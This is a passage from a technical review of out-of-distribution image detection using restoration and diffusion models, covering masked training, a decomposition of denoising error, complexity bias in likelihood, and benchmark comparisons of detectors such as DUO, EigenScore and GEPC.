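They measured restoration quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel error on which higher is better. The average over seven kinds of damage was 28.89 decibels with random masks of 8 by 8 pixels, 29.01 with random single pixels and 29.46 with the chosen pixels. Squared error was about 12 percent lower with the chosen pixels than with the 8 by 8 masks. Restoration therefore improved when the mask hid single pixels rather than patches, which removed too much fine detail, and improved further when it hid difficult regions. Kaiming He and colleagues got their best features for recognition with a much coarser mask, which hid 75 percent of the image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The best mask for accurate restoration may therefore not be the best one for learning to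 recognise objects.

Zhang and colleagues call their masks "semantic-aware", but they didn't test the features with a classifier. Their plots suggest that earlier restoration networks group images by type of damage, as did the super-resolution networks that Liu and colleagues examined in 2021. Masked training mixed these groups together, which is a step towards features that ignore damage, but such features don't necessarily represent content. After fine-tuning, the network could distinguish the types of damage again.

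They added DINOv2 partly to make up for the restorer's limited ability to learn the main content of images. When they fine-tuned only 30 percent of the layers, adding DINOv2 features alone improved quality almost as much as adding the chosen masks alone. Quality was 26.01 decibels with neither, 28.55 with the masks, 28.40 with DINOv2 and 28.88 with both.

### Features without restoration error

A network may also learn semantics that its restoration error doesn't reflect. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes. In each pair, one learned only to reconstruct images, while the other also learned to predict their labels from its code. The two could have the same reconstruction error, on both training and new images, even though classification accuracy ranged from 50 to almost 90 percent. A low error on ID images is therefore weak evidence of what the code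 contains. Balestriero and LeCun didn't measure errors on OOD images, so the better features might still have helped with detection.

Learning semantics can even increase the reconstruction error. Some of the restorations that He and colleagues present are plausible but differ from the original. A network that fills a hole with a reasonable but wrong object has understood the scene to some extent, but the difference still raises the out-of-distribution score.

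*Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with a detector called MOOD, which restores images only during training. A transformer first learns to predict codes for masked patches of images from ImageNet-21k, a large labelled collection. Li and colleagues then fine-tune it on the ImageNet-21k labels, and again on the labels of the ID dataset. At test time, the detector passes the whole image through the network and scores it by the Mahalanobis distance between its features and those of the ID images.

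MOOD's results are excellent, with an AUROC of 0.994 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues conclude that an effective restoration task is enough to produce features that distinguish OOD images. Their own comparison of the training stages suggests otherwise:

| Training stages | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked training only | 0.622 | 0.629 | 0.422 |
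| Masked training, ImageNet-21k labels | 0.895 | 0.900 | 0.620 |
| Masked training, ID labels | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.837 |
| All three | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.983 |

Without labels, MOOD scored 0.629 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, barely better than LMD, which scored 0.607 using restoration error and no ImageNet-21k images. In one-class tests on CIFAR-10, masked training alone scored 0.722, below ARNet's 0.866. Adding the ImageNet-21k labels to masked training raised its score to 0.979.

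The extra data also makes the test easier. Li and colleagues emphasise that they use no OOD samples, but ImageNet-21k covers so many everyday objects that it probably includes most CIFAR-100 categories. The network would then have already learned to tell apart many of the objects used as OOD examples in the test.

Masked training may still help beyond what the labels provide. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, MOOD scored 0.983, and a version trained on classification instead of masking scored 0.935. An earlier transformer trained on classification had reached 0.955 on the same pair, so the gain from masking could be smaller than that 0.048 difference. On a set of 30 ImageNet classes, the two kinds of training did almost equally well, with averages of 0.988 and 0.989.

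The choice of score also matters. With CIFAR-100 as ID and LSUN as OOD, the Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.963, while a score based on the network's gradients gave 0.384. A network can therefore contain useful information that a particular score doesn't capture. Li and colleagues don't report how well the restoration error itself would have worked. A fairer test would be to train a masked autoencoder on unlabelled ID images only, then compare its reconstruction error with a distance between its features as OOD scores.

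### Which kind of difficulty matters?

He and colleagues also compared masks that remove the same amount. Random masks hide patches all over the image, block masks hide large connected areas, and grid masks keep one patch in every four at regular intervals:

| Mask | Share hidden | Linear probing (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75% | 73.5 | 84.9 |
| Grid | 75% | 66.0 | 84.0 |
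| Block | 75% | 63.9 | 82.8 |
| Block | 50% | 72.3 | 83.9 |

Of the three 75 percent masks, the grid was the easiest to restore, with the lowest training loss and the sharpest restorations. Block masks were the hardest, with a higher loss and blurrier restorations, and fine-tuning a network pretrained with them was hardly better than training from scratch. Random masks were in between and gave the best features. Neither the amount removed nor the difficulty of restoring it predicts how good the features will be.

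A better explanation is that restoration teaches semantics when the network can infer the missing part, but only from the content of the image. Under a grid mask, every hidden patch has a visible patch close by, so the network can rely on local texture. Under heavy block masks, the visible part may contain too little information about the rest, and the network can do no better than predict a blurry average. This is an interpretation, because none of these studies measured how much the network could infer from texture and how much from content.

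Kong and colleagues varied the size of the hidden squares but always hid 75 percent of the image. In their table, linear probing accuracy rose from 62.6 percent with 8-by-8-pixel squares to 73.3 percent with 32-by-32-pixel squares, and accuracy on sketches rose from 10.7 to 28.3 percent. Larger squares make it harder to continue the texture from one side to the other, so accuracy should rise if the explanation is right. But the paper's text says that linear probing accuracy fell at the largest size. The text and the table agree about sketches, so the table is more likely to be right.

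A task that removes very little information can also teach a network as much as one that removes a lot, or more. Pathak and colleagues compared their inpainting network with one that had to identify the relative position of two patches from eight possibilities. That answer contains only three bits, while the inpainting network had to predict about 15,000 values. The two had similar classification scores, 55.3 and 56.5 percent. After other researchers rescaled the networks' initial weights, the network trained on patch positions reached 65.3 percent, while the inpainting network didn't improve. ARNet likewise gained far more from restoring an image's orientation than from restoring lost resolution.

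So a harder restoration task can teach semantics if local clues aren't enough to solve it but the rest of the image provides enough information. Most of the evidence for this, however, comes from large networks trained on more than a million varied photographs. A detector trained on a single class of CIFAR-10 sees only 5,000 small images and never has to tell that class from any other, so even a well-chosen mask may teach it much less about what its images show.

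## When does even an ideal restorer make smaller errors on unfamiliar images?

A restorer can make smaller errors on OOD images than on ID images for two reasons. One is that the network is imperfect, like the autoencoders that reconstruct some non-digits almost exactly, and a better network might fix this. The other is that some kinds of image are easier to restore than others, so part of the problem would remain even with the best possible restorer for the ID images. Javid and colleagues separate these two causes for networks that remove Gaussian noise, with squared error as the score.

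### The best guess is an average

A damaged image usually has more than one possible original. Suppose a pixel is missing and, among ID images that match the visible pixels, its value is 0.2 in three quarters and 0.8 in the rest. Guessing 0.2 gives an expected squared error of 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09. Guessing the average, 0.35, gives 0.0675, although none of those images has that value.

The same holds for whole images. Let $y$ be the damaged image and $m$ the average of all clean ID images that could have produced it, weighted by how probable each one is given $y$. For any guess $c$,

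$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x - c\|^2 \mid y\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\|x - m\|^2 \mid y\big] + \|m - c\|^2 .$$

The guess $c$ affects only the last term, which is zero when $c = m$. The ideal restorer therefore returns the average $m$, and its remaining error is the spread of the possible originals around $m$. A diffusion network trained on squared error approximates this average, as Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*.

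Even an ideal restorer makes errors on ID images, and it may return a blend of them that looks like none of them. An OOD image that resembles the blend will have a small error.

### The two parts of the error gap

Let $p$ be the ID source and $q$ the OOD source, and let $D_p$ and $D_q$ be the ideal restorers for each. A detector has at most $D_p$, and $D_q$ serves only for the analysis. On an OOD image, the best guess would be $D_q(y)$, but the detector uses $D_p(y)$. The identity above then splits its error into the error that $D_q$ would have made and the squared distance between the two guesses. Subtracting the average ID error gives Proposition 1 of Javid and colleagues:

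$$\Delta = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\|x - D_q(y)\|^2 - \mathbb{E}_p\|x - D_p(y)\|^2}_{\text{denoisability gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\|D_q(y) - D_p(y)\|^2}_{\text{mismatch}} .$$

$\Delta$ is the average OOD error minus the average ID error, so it must be positive for the detector to work. The denoisability gap compares how hard each kind of image is for its own ideal restorer, and is negative when the OOD images are easier. The mismatch is the extra error from using the wrong restorer, and can't be negative. The score is inverted exactly when the OOD images are easier by more than the mismatch.

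For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, the ideal restorer is $D_p(y) = y + s^2 \nabla \log p_s(y)$, where $p_s$ is the density of noisy ID images. The gradient points in the direction in which a small change to $y$ raises its log-probability fastest. The mismatch then becomes

$$s^4\, \mathbb{E}_q\big\|\nabla \log p_s(y) - \nabla \log q_s(y)\big\|^2 .$$

It is large if the ID and OOD restorers would move a noisy OOD image in very different directions.

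### How more noise can invert the score

Consider images with a single pixel. ID images have the value −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the only OOD image has the value 0. The detector adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to get $y$. The ratio of the probability that $y$ came from +1 to the probability that it came from −1 is $e^{2y/s^2}$, so the weighted average of the two values is

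$$D_p(y) = \tanh(y/s^2).$$

With light noise, $s = 0.5$, a noisy value of 0.5 almost certainly came from +1, and the restorer returns 0.96. With heavy noise, $s = 2$, the same value could easily have come from either, and the restorer returns 0.12. Averaged over the noise, the squared errors are:

| Noise | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|
| $s = 0.5$ | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| $s = 2$ | 0.80 | 0.17 |

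With light noise, the restorer moves most OOD inputs towards −1 or +1, and the score works. With heavy noise, its outputs stay near 0, which is wrong for both ID values but nearly right for the OOD value. The heavier noise therefore inverts the score, even though the restorer is ideal at both noise levels. The ideal restorer for the OOD image always returns 0 and makes no error, so the denoisability gap is minus the ID error, and the mismatch is the whole OOD error. At $s = 2$, the gap is −0.80 and the mismatch is 0.17.

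With extremely heavy noise, an ideal restorer returns the average ID image whatever it receives. Javid and colleagues prove that the error gap then approaches the total variance of the OOD images, minus that of the ID images, plus the squared distance between the two averages. In the example, this limit is 0 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the ID images are varied photographs, their average is probably blurry and nearly uniform, so a plain OOD image may be closer to it than most of the photographs are.

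### Images that are easier at every noise level

Reducing the noise doesn't always make the OOD error larger than the ID error. Suppose, as in the earlier example of likelihood failing, that the ID and OOD pixels both follow bell curves with mean 0, and that the standard deviation is 1 for ID and 0.5 for OOD. The ideal restorer is $D_p(y) = y/(1+s^2)$. At $s = 1$ it halves every input, and the average error is 0.50 for ID and 0.31 for OOD. The denoisability gap is −0.30 and the mismatch is 0.11. The errors are almost equal at $s = 0.1$, but the OOD error remains smaller at every noise level.

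Javid and colleagues prove this for bell-shaped distributions in any number of dimensions, if both have the same mean and the OOD data vary less than the ID data in at least one direction and no more in any other. If the OOD data vary by the same amounts but in different directions, the gap can't be negative.

Trained denoisers stood in for the ideal ones to measure the two terms on real images, with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID and SVHN as OOD. A denoiser trained on SVHN had smaller errors on house numbers than the CIFAR denoisers had on CIFAR photographs, so the denoisability gap was negative. The mismatch offset only 18 to 51 percent of that gap, depending on the noise level and the dataset pair, so the score stayed inverted. The sum of the two estimated terms differed from the observed gap by at most 1.3 percent at light noise and at most 8.3 percent overall.

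This explains why squared error so often ranks house numbers as more familiar than the photographs a model was trained on. But the stand-ins are less reliable for the mismatch than for each denoiser's error on its own kind of image. That error should be close to the ideal, because training minimised it directly. The mismatch depends on how the CIFAR-10 denoiser handles noisy house numbers, which it never received in training. An ideal CIFAR-10 restorer might handle them much worse, which would make the mismatch larger, so the measurements don't rule out that an ideal restorer would have ranked these datasets correctly.

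### Complexity and likelihood

Images of house numbers are easy to denoise because they contain little detail. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found that likelihood also depends on how much detail an image contains. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 12 datasets. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods, followed by greyscale drawings and digits on empty backgrounds, and random noise had the lowest.

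They varied complexity alone by averaging random-noise images over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels on a side, the last of which leaves a single colour. The likelihood rose with each increase in block size. They also estimated an image's complexity by the number of bits a lossless compressor such as PNG needs to store it. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was stronger than −0.9, so file size alone would detect OOD images about as well as the model.

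Likelihood and denoising error share this bias for a mathematical reason. Aharoni and Pfister (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models*, show that for data with finitely many possible values, such as ordinary pixels, half the total squared error over all noise levels equals the average negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\log p(x)] = \frac{1}{2} \int_0^\infty \mathbb{E}_q\|x - D_p(y)\|^2 \, d\rho, \qquad \rho = 1/s^2 .$$

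Applying this to both sources turns Proposition 1 into a statement about likelihood. The denoisability gap adds up to the difference between the two sources' entropies, where a source's entropy is the average length of the shortest possible description of its images. The mismatch adds up to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra length from describing OOD images with a code designed for ID images. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) gives the KL relation for a single number with added noise.

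Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, had already used the same two quantities to explain why likelihood fails. OOD images with much lower entropy can have higher average likelihood than ID images, even under a perfect model.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show when a score that puts ID and OOD images in the wrong order on average also puts most pairs of one ID and one OOD image in the wrong order. If the two average scores are in the wrong order and differ by $\mu$, and the variances of the ID and OOD scores add up to $\sigma^2$, then at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$ of the pairs are in the wrong order. For $\mu = 3\sigma$, this is at least 8/9, or about 89 percent. The inequality uses only means and variances, so it also applies to restoration error.

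The usual remedy is to subtract the complexity. Serrà and colleagues use the score

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

where $L$ is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per pixel value. The compressor acts as a general model of all images, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy of the incoming images cancels on average. With Glow, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.083 to 0.950. For CIFAR-100 it rose only from 0.582 to 0.736, and the corrected score also flagged new CIFAR-10 images relative to the training images, with an AUROC of 0.618. PixelCNN++ had less of this problem (0.514) but scored only 0.535 against CIFAR-100. Removing the effect of complexity corrects the inversion, but it leaves the detector with little to go on when the OOD images are as complex as the ID ones.

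Complexity affects diffusion models too. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity strongly influences the part of the likelihood estimate that comes from low noise levels. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) plots several OOD scores against PNG size. All except the paper's own score show a strong complexity bias, even among ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

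An experiment in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) changed the entropy of OOD images directly by perturbing them. Perturbations stronger than about 0.01 raised the AUROC of likelihood to almost 1. This supports the entropy explanation, but the procedure can't serve as a detector because a developer doesn't know which images to perturb.

### What trained denoisers add to the problem

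Entropy can't be the whole explanation if no OOD image could have come from the ID source. A perfect model would then give every OOD image zero probability, and its likelihood would separate the two sources without error. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that real models don't behave this way, which suggests they fit the data imperfectly.

The same is true of restoration error at light noise. In the example with −1, 0 and +1, as the noise shrinks to zero, the ID error does too, but the OOD error approaches 1, the squared distance from 0 to the nearest ID value. An ideal restorer replaces a slightly noisy OOD image with the nearest image in the ID source, whereas trained networks tend to remove the noise and change little else.

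Kadkhodaie and colleagues offer a reason. They studied networks without constant terms, whose output can be written as

$$D(y) = \lambda_1 (b_1^\top y)\, b_1 + \lambda_2 (b_2^\top y)\, b_2 + \cdots$$

The network breaks the noisy image into a sum of patterns $b_k$ and multiplies each pattern by a factor $\lambda_k$, which is near 1 for patterns it keeps and near 0 for those it removes as noise. The patterns depend on the input. In a network trained on 100,000 faces, they were waves that followed the contours of each input face and filled its smooth regions.

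A denoiser of this type does best on images that need few patterns. If a pattern has strength $c_k$ in the clean image, the smallest achievable error for fixed patterns is

$$\sum_k \frac{s^2 c_k^2}{c_k^2 + s^2} .$$

With $s = 1$, an image with a single pattern of squared strength 4 has an error of 0.8, while an image with four patterns, each of squared strength 1, has an error of 2 despite having the same total squared strength. Plain images with clean outlines resemble the first image, whatever they depict.

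Part of this preference comes from the network rather than its training data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a network on images of a disk that varied in only five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, disk brightness and background brightness. At light noise, an ideal denoiser would keep five patterns and discard the rest. The trained network kept those five but also kept waves along the disk's edge and in the background, which none of these five changes could produce. They also found that a network trained on faces whose pixels had all been shuffled in the same way performed much worse than one trained on normal faces, although an ideal denoiser would do equally well on both sets of images.

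This suggests that a denoiser trained on one source would preserve outlines and smooth areas in images from another, which would reduce the mismatch that a detector relies on. Javid and colleagues cite the work for this point, but its tests used new faces, bedrooms and synthetic shapes from the same source as the training images, so the evidence about OOD images is indirect.

### Measuring uncertainty instead of error

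In the one-pixel example, the heavy-noise restorer returns almost the right answer for the OOD image, but only because it can't decide between −1 and +1. Its uncertainty can still give the OOD image away. The variance of the two possible originals given $y$ is $1 - \tanh^2(y/s^2)$, which is highest at $y = 0$:

| Noise | Average variance for ID inputs | Average variance for the OOD input |
|---|---|---|
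| $s = 0.5$ | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| $s = 2$ | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The OOD value is higher at both noise levels, though only just under heavy noise.

Javid and colleagues prove a general version, the two-sheet theorem. The ID data lie on two parallel flat sheets a distance $\omega$ apart, and the OOD data lie on the plane halfway between them, with the same spread along the sheets. The distance between the sheets in units of the noise is $\zeta = \omega/s$. The reconstruction score is inverted when $\zeta$ is below some threshold and correct when it is above a higher one. The total variance of the possible originals is larger on average for OOD data at every noise level. The one-pixel example is the case in which each sheet is a single point and $\zeta = 2/s$, which is 4 under light noise and 1 under heavy noise.

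A detector can measure this variance without knowing the possible originals. By Miyasawa's identity, the variance equals $s^2$ times the slope of the ideal denoiser. Here the slope of $\tanh(y/s^2)$ is $(1 - \tanh^2(y/s^2))/s^2$, so the identity gives the correct variance, $1 - \tanh^2(y/s^2)$. Where the variance is large, a small change in the input changes the restorer's output a lot.

DUO, the detector of Javid and colleagues, measures how strongly the features in an intermediate layer $\phi$ of the denoiser respond to such changes, rather than its output. It moves the noisy image a short distance $\delta$ forwards and backwards along each of 32 random directions $v_j$ and records

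$$r_j = \frac{\phi(y + \delta v_j) - \phi(y - \delta v_j)}{2\delta} .$$

From these responses it finds the three directions in feature space with the strongest response and sums their squared strengths to get the sensitivity score. DUO standardises this score and the reconstruction error on ID images, then takes their weighted average.

The method needs no OOD images to choose its settings. It picks the layer whose sensitivity best distinguishes ID images from rotated or vertically flipped copies of themselves, and the noise levels at which sensitivity varies least among ID images. It considers only light and moderate noise, because the difference in the ideal denoiser's uncertainty vanishes as the noise hides the input. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, sensitivity alone reaches an AUROC of 0.988, compared with 0.148 for squared error alone.

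The theorem doesn't fully explain this success, because it concerns only the output of an ideal denoiser. When Javid and colleagues compared layers of trained networks at one noise level, only the intermediate layers were more sensitive to OOD images (SVHN) than to ID images. The output was about equally sensitive to both, or less sensitive to SVHN. The paper uses a feature constructed for the two-sheet model to show that later layers can suppress such a signal, but no theory identifies the right layer in a trained network.

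The theorem also assumes that OOD data lie between groups of ID data. In the bell-curve example, the ideal denoiser has the same slope everywhere, so its sensitivity can't distinguish OOD from ID inputs, although squared error is inverted at every noise level. If the OOD point in the one-pixel example were 3 instead of 0, a denoiser at $s = 0.5$ would assign almost all the probability to +1. Its uncertainty would be lower than for ID inputs, but its squared error would be about 4. Combining the two scores makes sense because they can fail on different images.

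### Does this apply to inpainting and LPIPS?

The split into a denoisability gap and a mismatch doesn't rely on Gaussian noise until the step that introduces gradients, so it also holds for a restorer that fills a hole with the average of all possible fillings, scored by squared error. But that average may not exist for an OOD image. Any image with Gaussian noise could have come from a face, however improbably, but there may be no face that matches the visible part of a fire hydrant. How a trained network fills the hole then depends on how it generalises, which the theorem doesn't cover.

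Diffusion inpainting also doesn't return the average, because it draws one possible filling at random. In the one-pixel example at $s = 2$, a restorer that samples this way returns the correct ID value 60 percent of the time. Otherwise it returns the opposite value, which gives an error of 4, so the average ID error is 1.6. The OOD error is always 1, since both possible outputs are one unit away from 0. The average error is still higher for ID than for OOD, but over many attempts the median error is 0 for ID and 1 for OOD, which separates them perfectly. LMD uses the median, which could therefore protect it from some inversions that the theorem predicts for the ideal denoiser.

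The proof of Proposition 1 doesn't carry over to LPIPS. The average of the possible originals is the best guess for squared pixel error, but it can be a blurry image that is far from all of them in LPIPS distance. The cross term that vanishes in the proof generally doesn't vanish for LPIPS, which compares nonlinear, rescaled features. An LPIPS score could still be inverted, but Proposition 1 can't be used to predict when. The only clear evidence is LMD's result for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where switching from squared error to LPIPS corrected the inversion. On that pair, the advantage of plain images depended on measuring the error in pixels.

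## How well do these detectors work now, and where do they fail?

In November 2026, Javid and colleagues compared DUO, which adds feature sensitivity to reconstruction error, with 12 other detectors. CelebA, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each served as ID against the other three, which gives 12 pairs. The runner-up was the detector that Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues presented in *EigenScore* (2025), which measures how uncertain a denoiser is about the clean image. The table shows the average AUROC for each ID dataset, along with the results of two older restoration detectors, LMD and DDPM-OOD:

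| ID dataset | LMD | DDPM-OOD | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.895 | 0.947 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.752 | 0.735 | 0.854 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.637 | 0.609 | 0.577 | 0.680 |
| All 12 pairs | 0.771 | 0.817 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

When the ID images are all faces or all house numbers, the best detectors make almost no mistakes. When the ID images come from CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, even DUO has an average AUROC of only 0.680. Its AUROC against CelebA's faces is 0.544, barely better than chance.

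DDPM-OOD has an average AUROC of 0.817, but few of its 12 results are close to that. Seven are above 0.92, four are below 0.65, and only one lies between. They range from 0.996 for SVHN against CelebA to 0.462 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Depending on the images, a developer could get a very good detector or a nearly useless one.

About two thirds of DUO's lead over EigenScore comes from the three pairs in which SVHN is the OOD dataset. Used alone, DUO's reconstruction error has an AUROC below 0.15 on two of those pairs, which lowers its average over all 12 pairs to 0.704. Sensitivity alone averages 0.856.

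Adding the error to the sensitivity helps most when SVHN is the ID dataset, where it raises the AUROC against CIFAR-10 from 0.861 to 0.995. But for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, it lowers the AUROC from 0.899 to 0.839. For CIFAR-100 against CelebA, the error alone (0.697) does better than the combination (0.544). DUO sets the weight of each signal using rotated and flipped ID images, which aren't enough to predict every case where adding the error helps or hurts. When Javid and colleagues used images from one OOD dataset to choose the network layer and noise levels, the average AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.920.

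Each test used only 500 ID and 500 OOD images, so small differences between detectors mean little. With this many images, an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.017, by a standard approximation. DUO's 0.657 and EigenScore's 0.642 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 are therefore practically the same.

### Harder pairs and larger images

Javid and colleagues also tested near-OOD pairs and larger images. ImageNet-64 contains ImageNet photographs at 64 by 64 pixels, FFHQ-256 contains human faces at 256 by 256, and AFHQ contains animal faces.

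| ID vs OOD | LMD | DDPM-OOD | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.618 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.569 | 0.462 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet | 0.592 | 0.570 | 0.899 | 0.952 |
| CIFAR-100 vs TinyImageNet | 0.558 | 0.457 | 0.755 | 0.855 |
| ImageNet-64 vs SVHN | 0.901 | 0.208 | 0.755 | 0.952 |
| ImageNet-64 vs Textures | 0.486 | 0.570 | 0.709 | 0.813 |
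| FFHQ-256 vs AFHQ | 0.485 | – | 0.532 | 0.999 |
| FFHQ-256 vs microscope images | 0.552 | – | 0.899 | 0.999 |

DUO averages 0.835 on the four near-OOD pairs, 0.882 on ImageNet-64 and 0.999 on the large faces. LMD does surprisingly poorly on the faces. In its own paper, with a model trained on the same face dataset, it separated faces from ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 0.991. Microscope images look even less like faces than most photographs do, so the fall to 0.552 may be due more to the settings than to inpainting itself.

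Progress on easier pairs has been modest since 2023. With CIFAR-10 as ID, DUO averages 0.960 against SVHN, LSUN, iSUN and Textures, while the super-resolution version of SR-OOD averages 0.919 against the same four. SR-OOD had the advantage of being tuned with OOD images, and it also uses the pretrained network inside LPIPS, which DUO doesn't need.

Near-OOD detection is also difficult for data other than images. Javid and colleagues applied DUO to diffusion models that plan the movements of simulated walking robots. DUO detected random movements with an AUROC of at least 0.997. But when the ID data came from the training history of a moderately skilled controller, its AUROC was only 0.513 to 0.579 on movements by the finished controller, which resemble part of that history.

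### What newer detectors measure instead

A diffusion model can turn an image into noise along a path that involves no randomness. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, use the geometry of this path to detect OOD images. Their detector, DiffPath, records the network's noise predictions at ten points, which give the path's rate of change, and the differences between successive predictions, which approximate its curvature. It sums the values, squares and cubes of each, giving six numbers per image. It then fits a probability distribution to the numbers from ID images and flags any image whose numbers are improbable. Because it flags unusually low numbers as well as high ones, an OOD image can't pass merely by being simple. For example, if a number lies between 9 and 11 for nearly all ID images, both 5 and 15 are flagged.

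DiffPath uses one diffusion model for every ID dataset. Its average AUROC over 12 pairs is 0.931 with a model trained on CelebA and 0.850 with one trained on ImageNet. Part of the difference comes from pairs where CelebA is the OOD dataset, because the CelebA model was trained on the images it has to flag. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the AUROC is 0.897 with the CelebA model and 0.502 with the ImageNet model. Javid and colleagues also ran DiffPath with a CelebA model, which gives it an advantage on some of their pairs that a developer without OOD images wouldn't have.

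EigenScore measures the posterior covariance, which is the spread of the clean images that could have produced a noisy one. Like DUO, it makes small changes to the noisy image, but it measures the effect on the denoised output rather than on features inside the network. It also searches for the directions with the strongest response, whereas DUO tries a fixed set of random ones. The score adds up the spread along the top few directions, standardised at each noise level against ID images.

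Shoushtari and colleagues argue that this uncertainty must be higher for OOD images, but their proof doesn't establish it. They show that an ideal ID denoiser makes larger errors on OOD images than an ideal OOD denoiser would, and infer that it also makes larger errors on OOD images than on ID images. That inference fails in the earlier bell-curve example, where the ideal ID denoiser makes smaller errors on OOD data at every noise level. Their experiments also cast doubt on it, since squared error averages an AUROC of only 0.652 over the 12 pairs, compared with 0.834 for EigenScore at the same noise levels. The two-sheet theorem of Javid and colleagues gives a better reason to expect uncertainty to help, though only for certain arrangements of the data.

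In February 2026, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, proposed checking whether a diffusion model responds consistently when the image is flipped, rotated or shifted by one pixel. If the network's correction brightens the top left corner of a noisy image, it should brighten the top right corner of the mirror image. GEPC transforms the noisy image $x_t$, applies the network, reverses the transformation and measures the difference from the ordinary output:

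$$\big\|P_g^{-1} s(P_g x_t) - s(x_t)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $P_g$ is the transformation and $s$ is the network's estimate of the direction that makes the image more probable. The difference should be small on ID images if the ID source has these symmetries. Aligned faces don't, since they are never upside down in the training data, yet GEPC does best with CelebA as ID, averaging 0.945 in the comparison by Javid and colleagues. This is possibly because GEPC also compares each result with the typical values for ID images, so it can use any level of inconsistency that is typical of them, high or low.

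The same research group went further in May. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, ignore the denoised image altogether. They add a little noise, pass the image through the network once, and record the features in one layer of the encoder and one late layer of the decoder. For each feature channel they compute the mean and standard deviation over all image positions. The score is the average squared deviation of these $D$ numbers from their ID means, in units of their ID variances:

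$$S(x) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{(z_j - \mu_j)^2}{v_j} .$$

If a feature has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4 on in-distribution (ID) images, a value of 9 adds (9 − 5)²/4 = 4 to the score, compared with an average of about 1 for ID images. The score resembles the Mahalanobis distance that Denouden and colleagues added to an autoencoder's reconstruction error in 2018, but it leaves out the reconstruction error and ignores correlations between features.

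### What a score costs

Javid and colleagues timed six detectors on one A100 graphics processor, with one image at a time:

| Detector | Passes through the network | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 |

At these speeds, LMD would need about 22 days to check 10,000 images and DUO about 47 minutes. The number of passes is a poor predictor of running time because some passes can run in parallel. DUO's test directions are independent, so its 197 passes take as long as DiffPath's ten, which have to run in order. Even GEPC's 0.15 seconds is too slow to check every frame of ordinary video on one processor, although the internal snapshots, which need only one pass, might be fast enough.

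### Why published results disagree

Results for the same detector on the same pair of datasets vary widely between papers. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DDPM-OOD has an AUROC of 0.979 in the original paper by Graham and colleagues, 0.944 in a comparison by Javid and colleagues, and 0.390 in one by Heng and colleagues. The last figure is close to the 0.402 that Graham and colleagues obtained with squared error alone, so Heng and colleagues' reimplementation may have gained little from LPIPS, although they describe the method as using perceptual quality.

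EigenScore's average AUROC over the 12 pairs is 0.869 in its original paper and 0.838 in the later comparison. Most of the difference comes from CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where its AUROC falls from 0.700 to 0.427. In the original paper, Shoushtari and colleagues tuned the number of noise levels on validation data. With one fixed set of levels, their result for that pair was 0.448.

A paper can also misdescribe the comparison it reports. *GEPC* lists the results of several rivals as coming from a single model trained on CelebA, but many of the figures match those of Heng and colleagues, who stress that these rivals need a separate model for each ID dataset. The likelihood results can't all come from one model, because swapping the ID and OOD datasets would then only reverse the ranking, and the two AUROCs would add up to 1. For CIFAR-10 and CelebA, they are 0.574 and 0.814.

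Rouzoumka and colleagues designed their May study to remove such differences. Every detector used the same diffusion model, noise levels and image processing, with CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA as ID datasets and 12 pairs in total. They ran the comparison with models trained on CIFAR-10 and again with models trained on CelebA, using two network designs each time. The ranges cover the two designs:

| Detector | Passes | AUROC with CIFAR-10 models | AUROC with CelebA models |
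|---|---|---|---|
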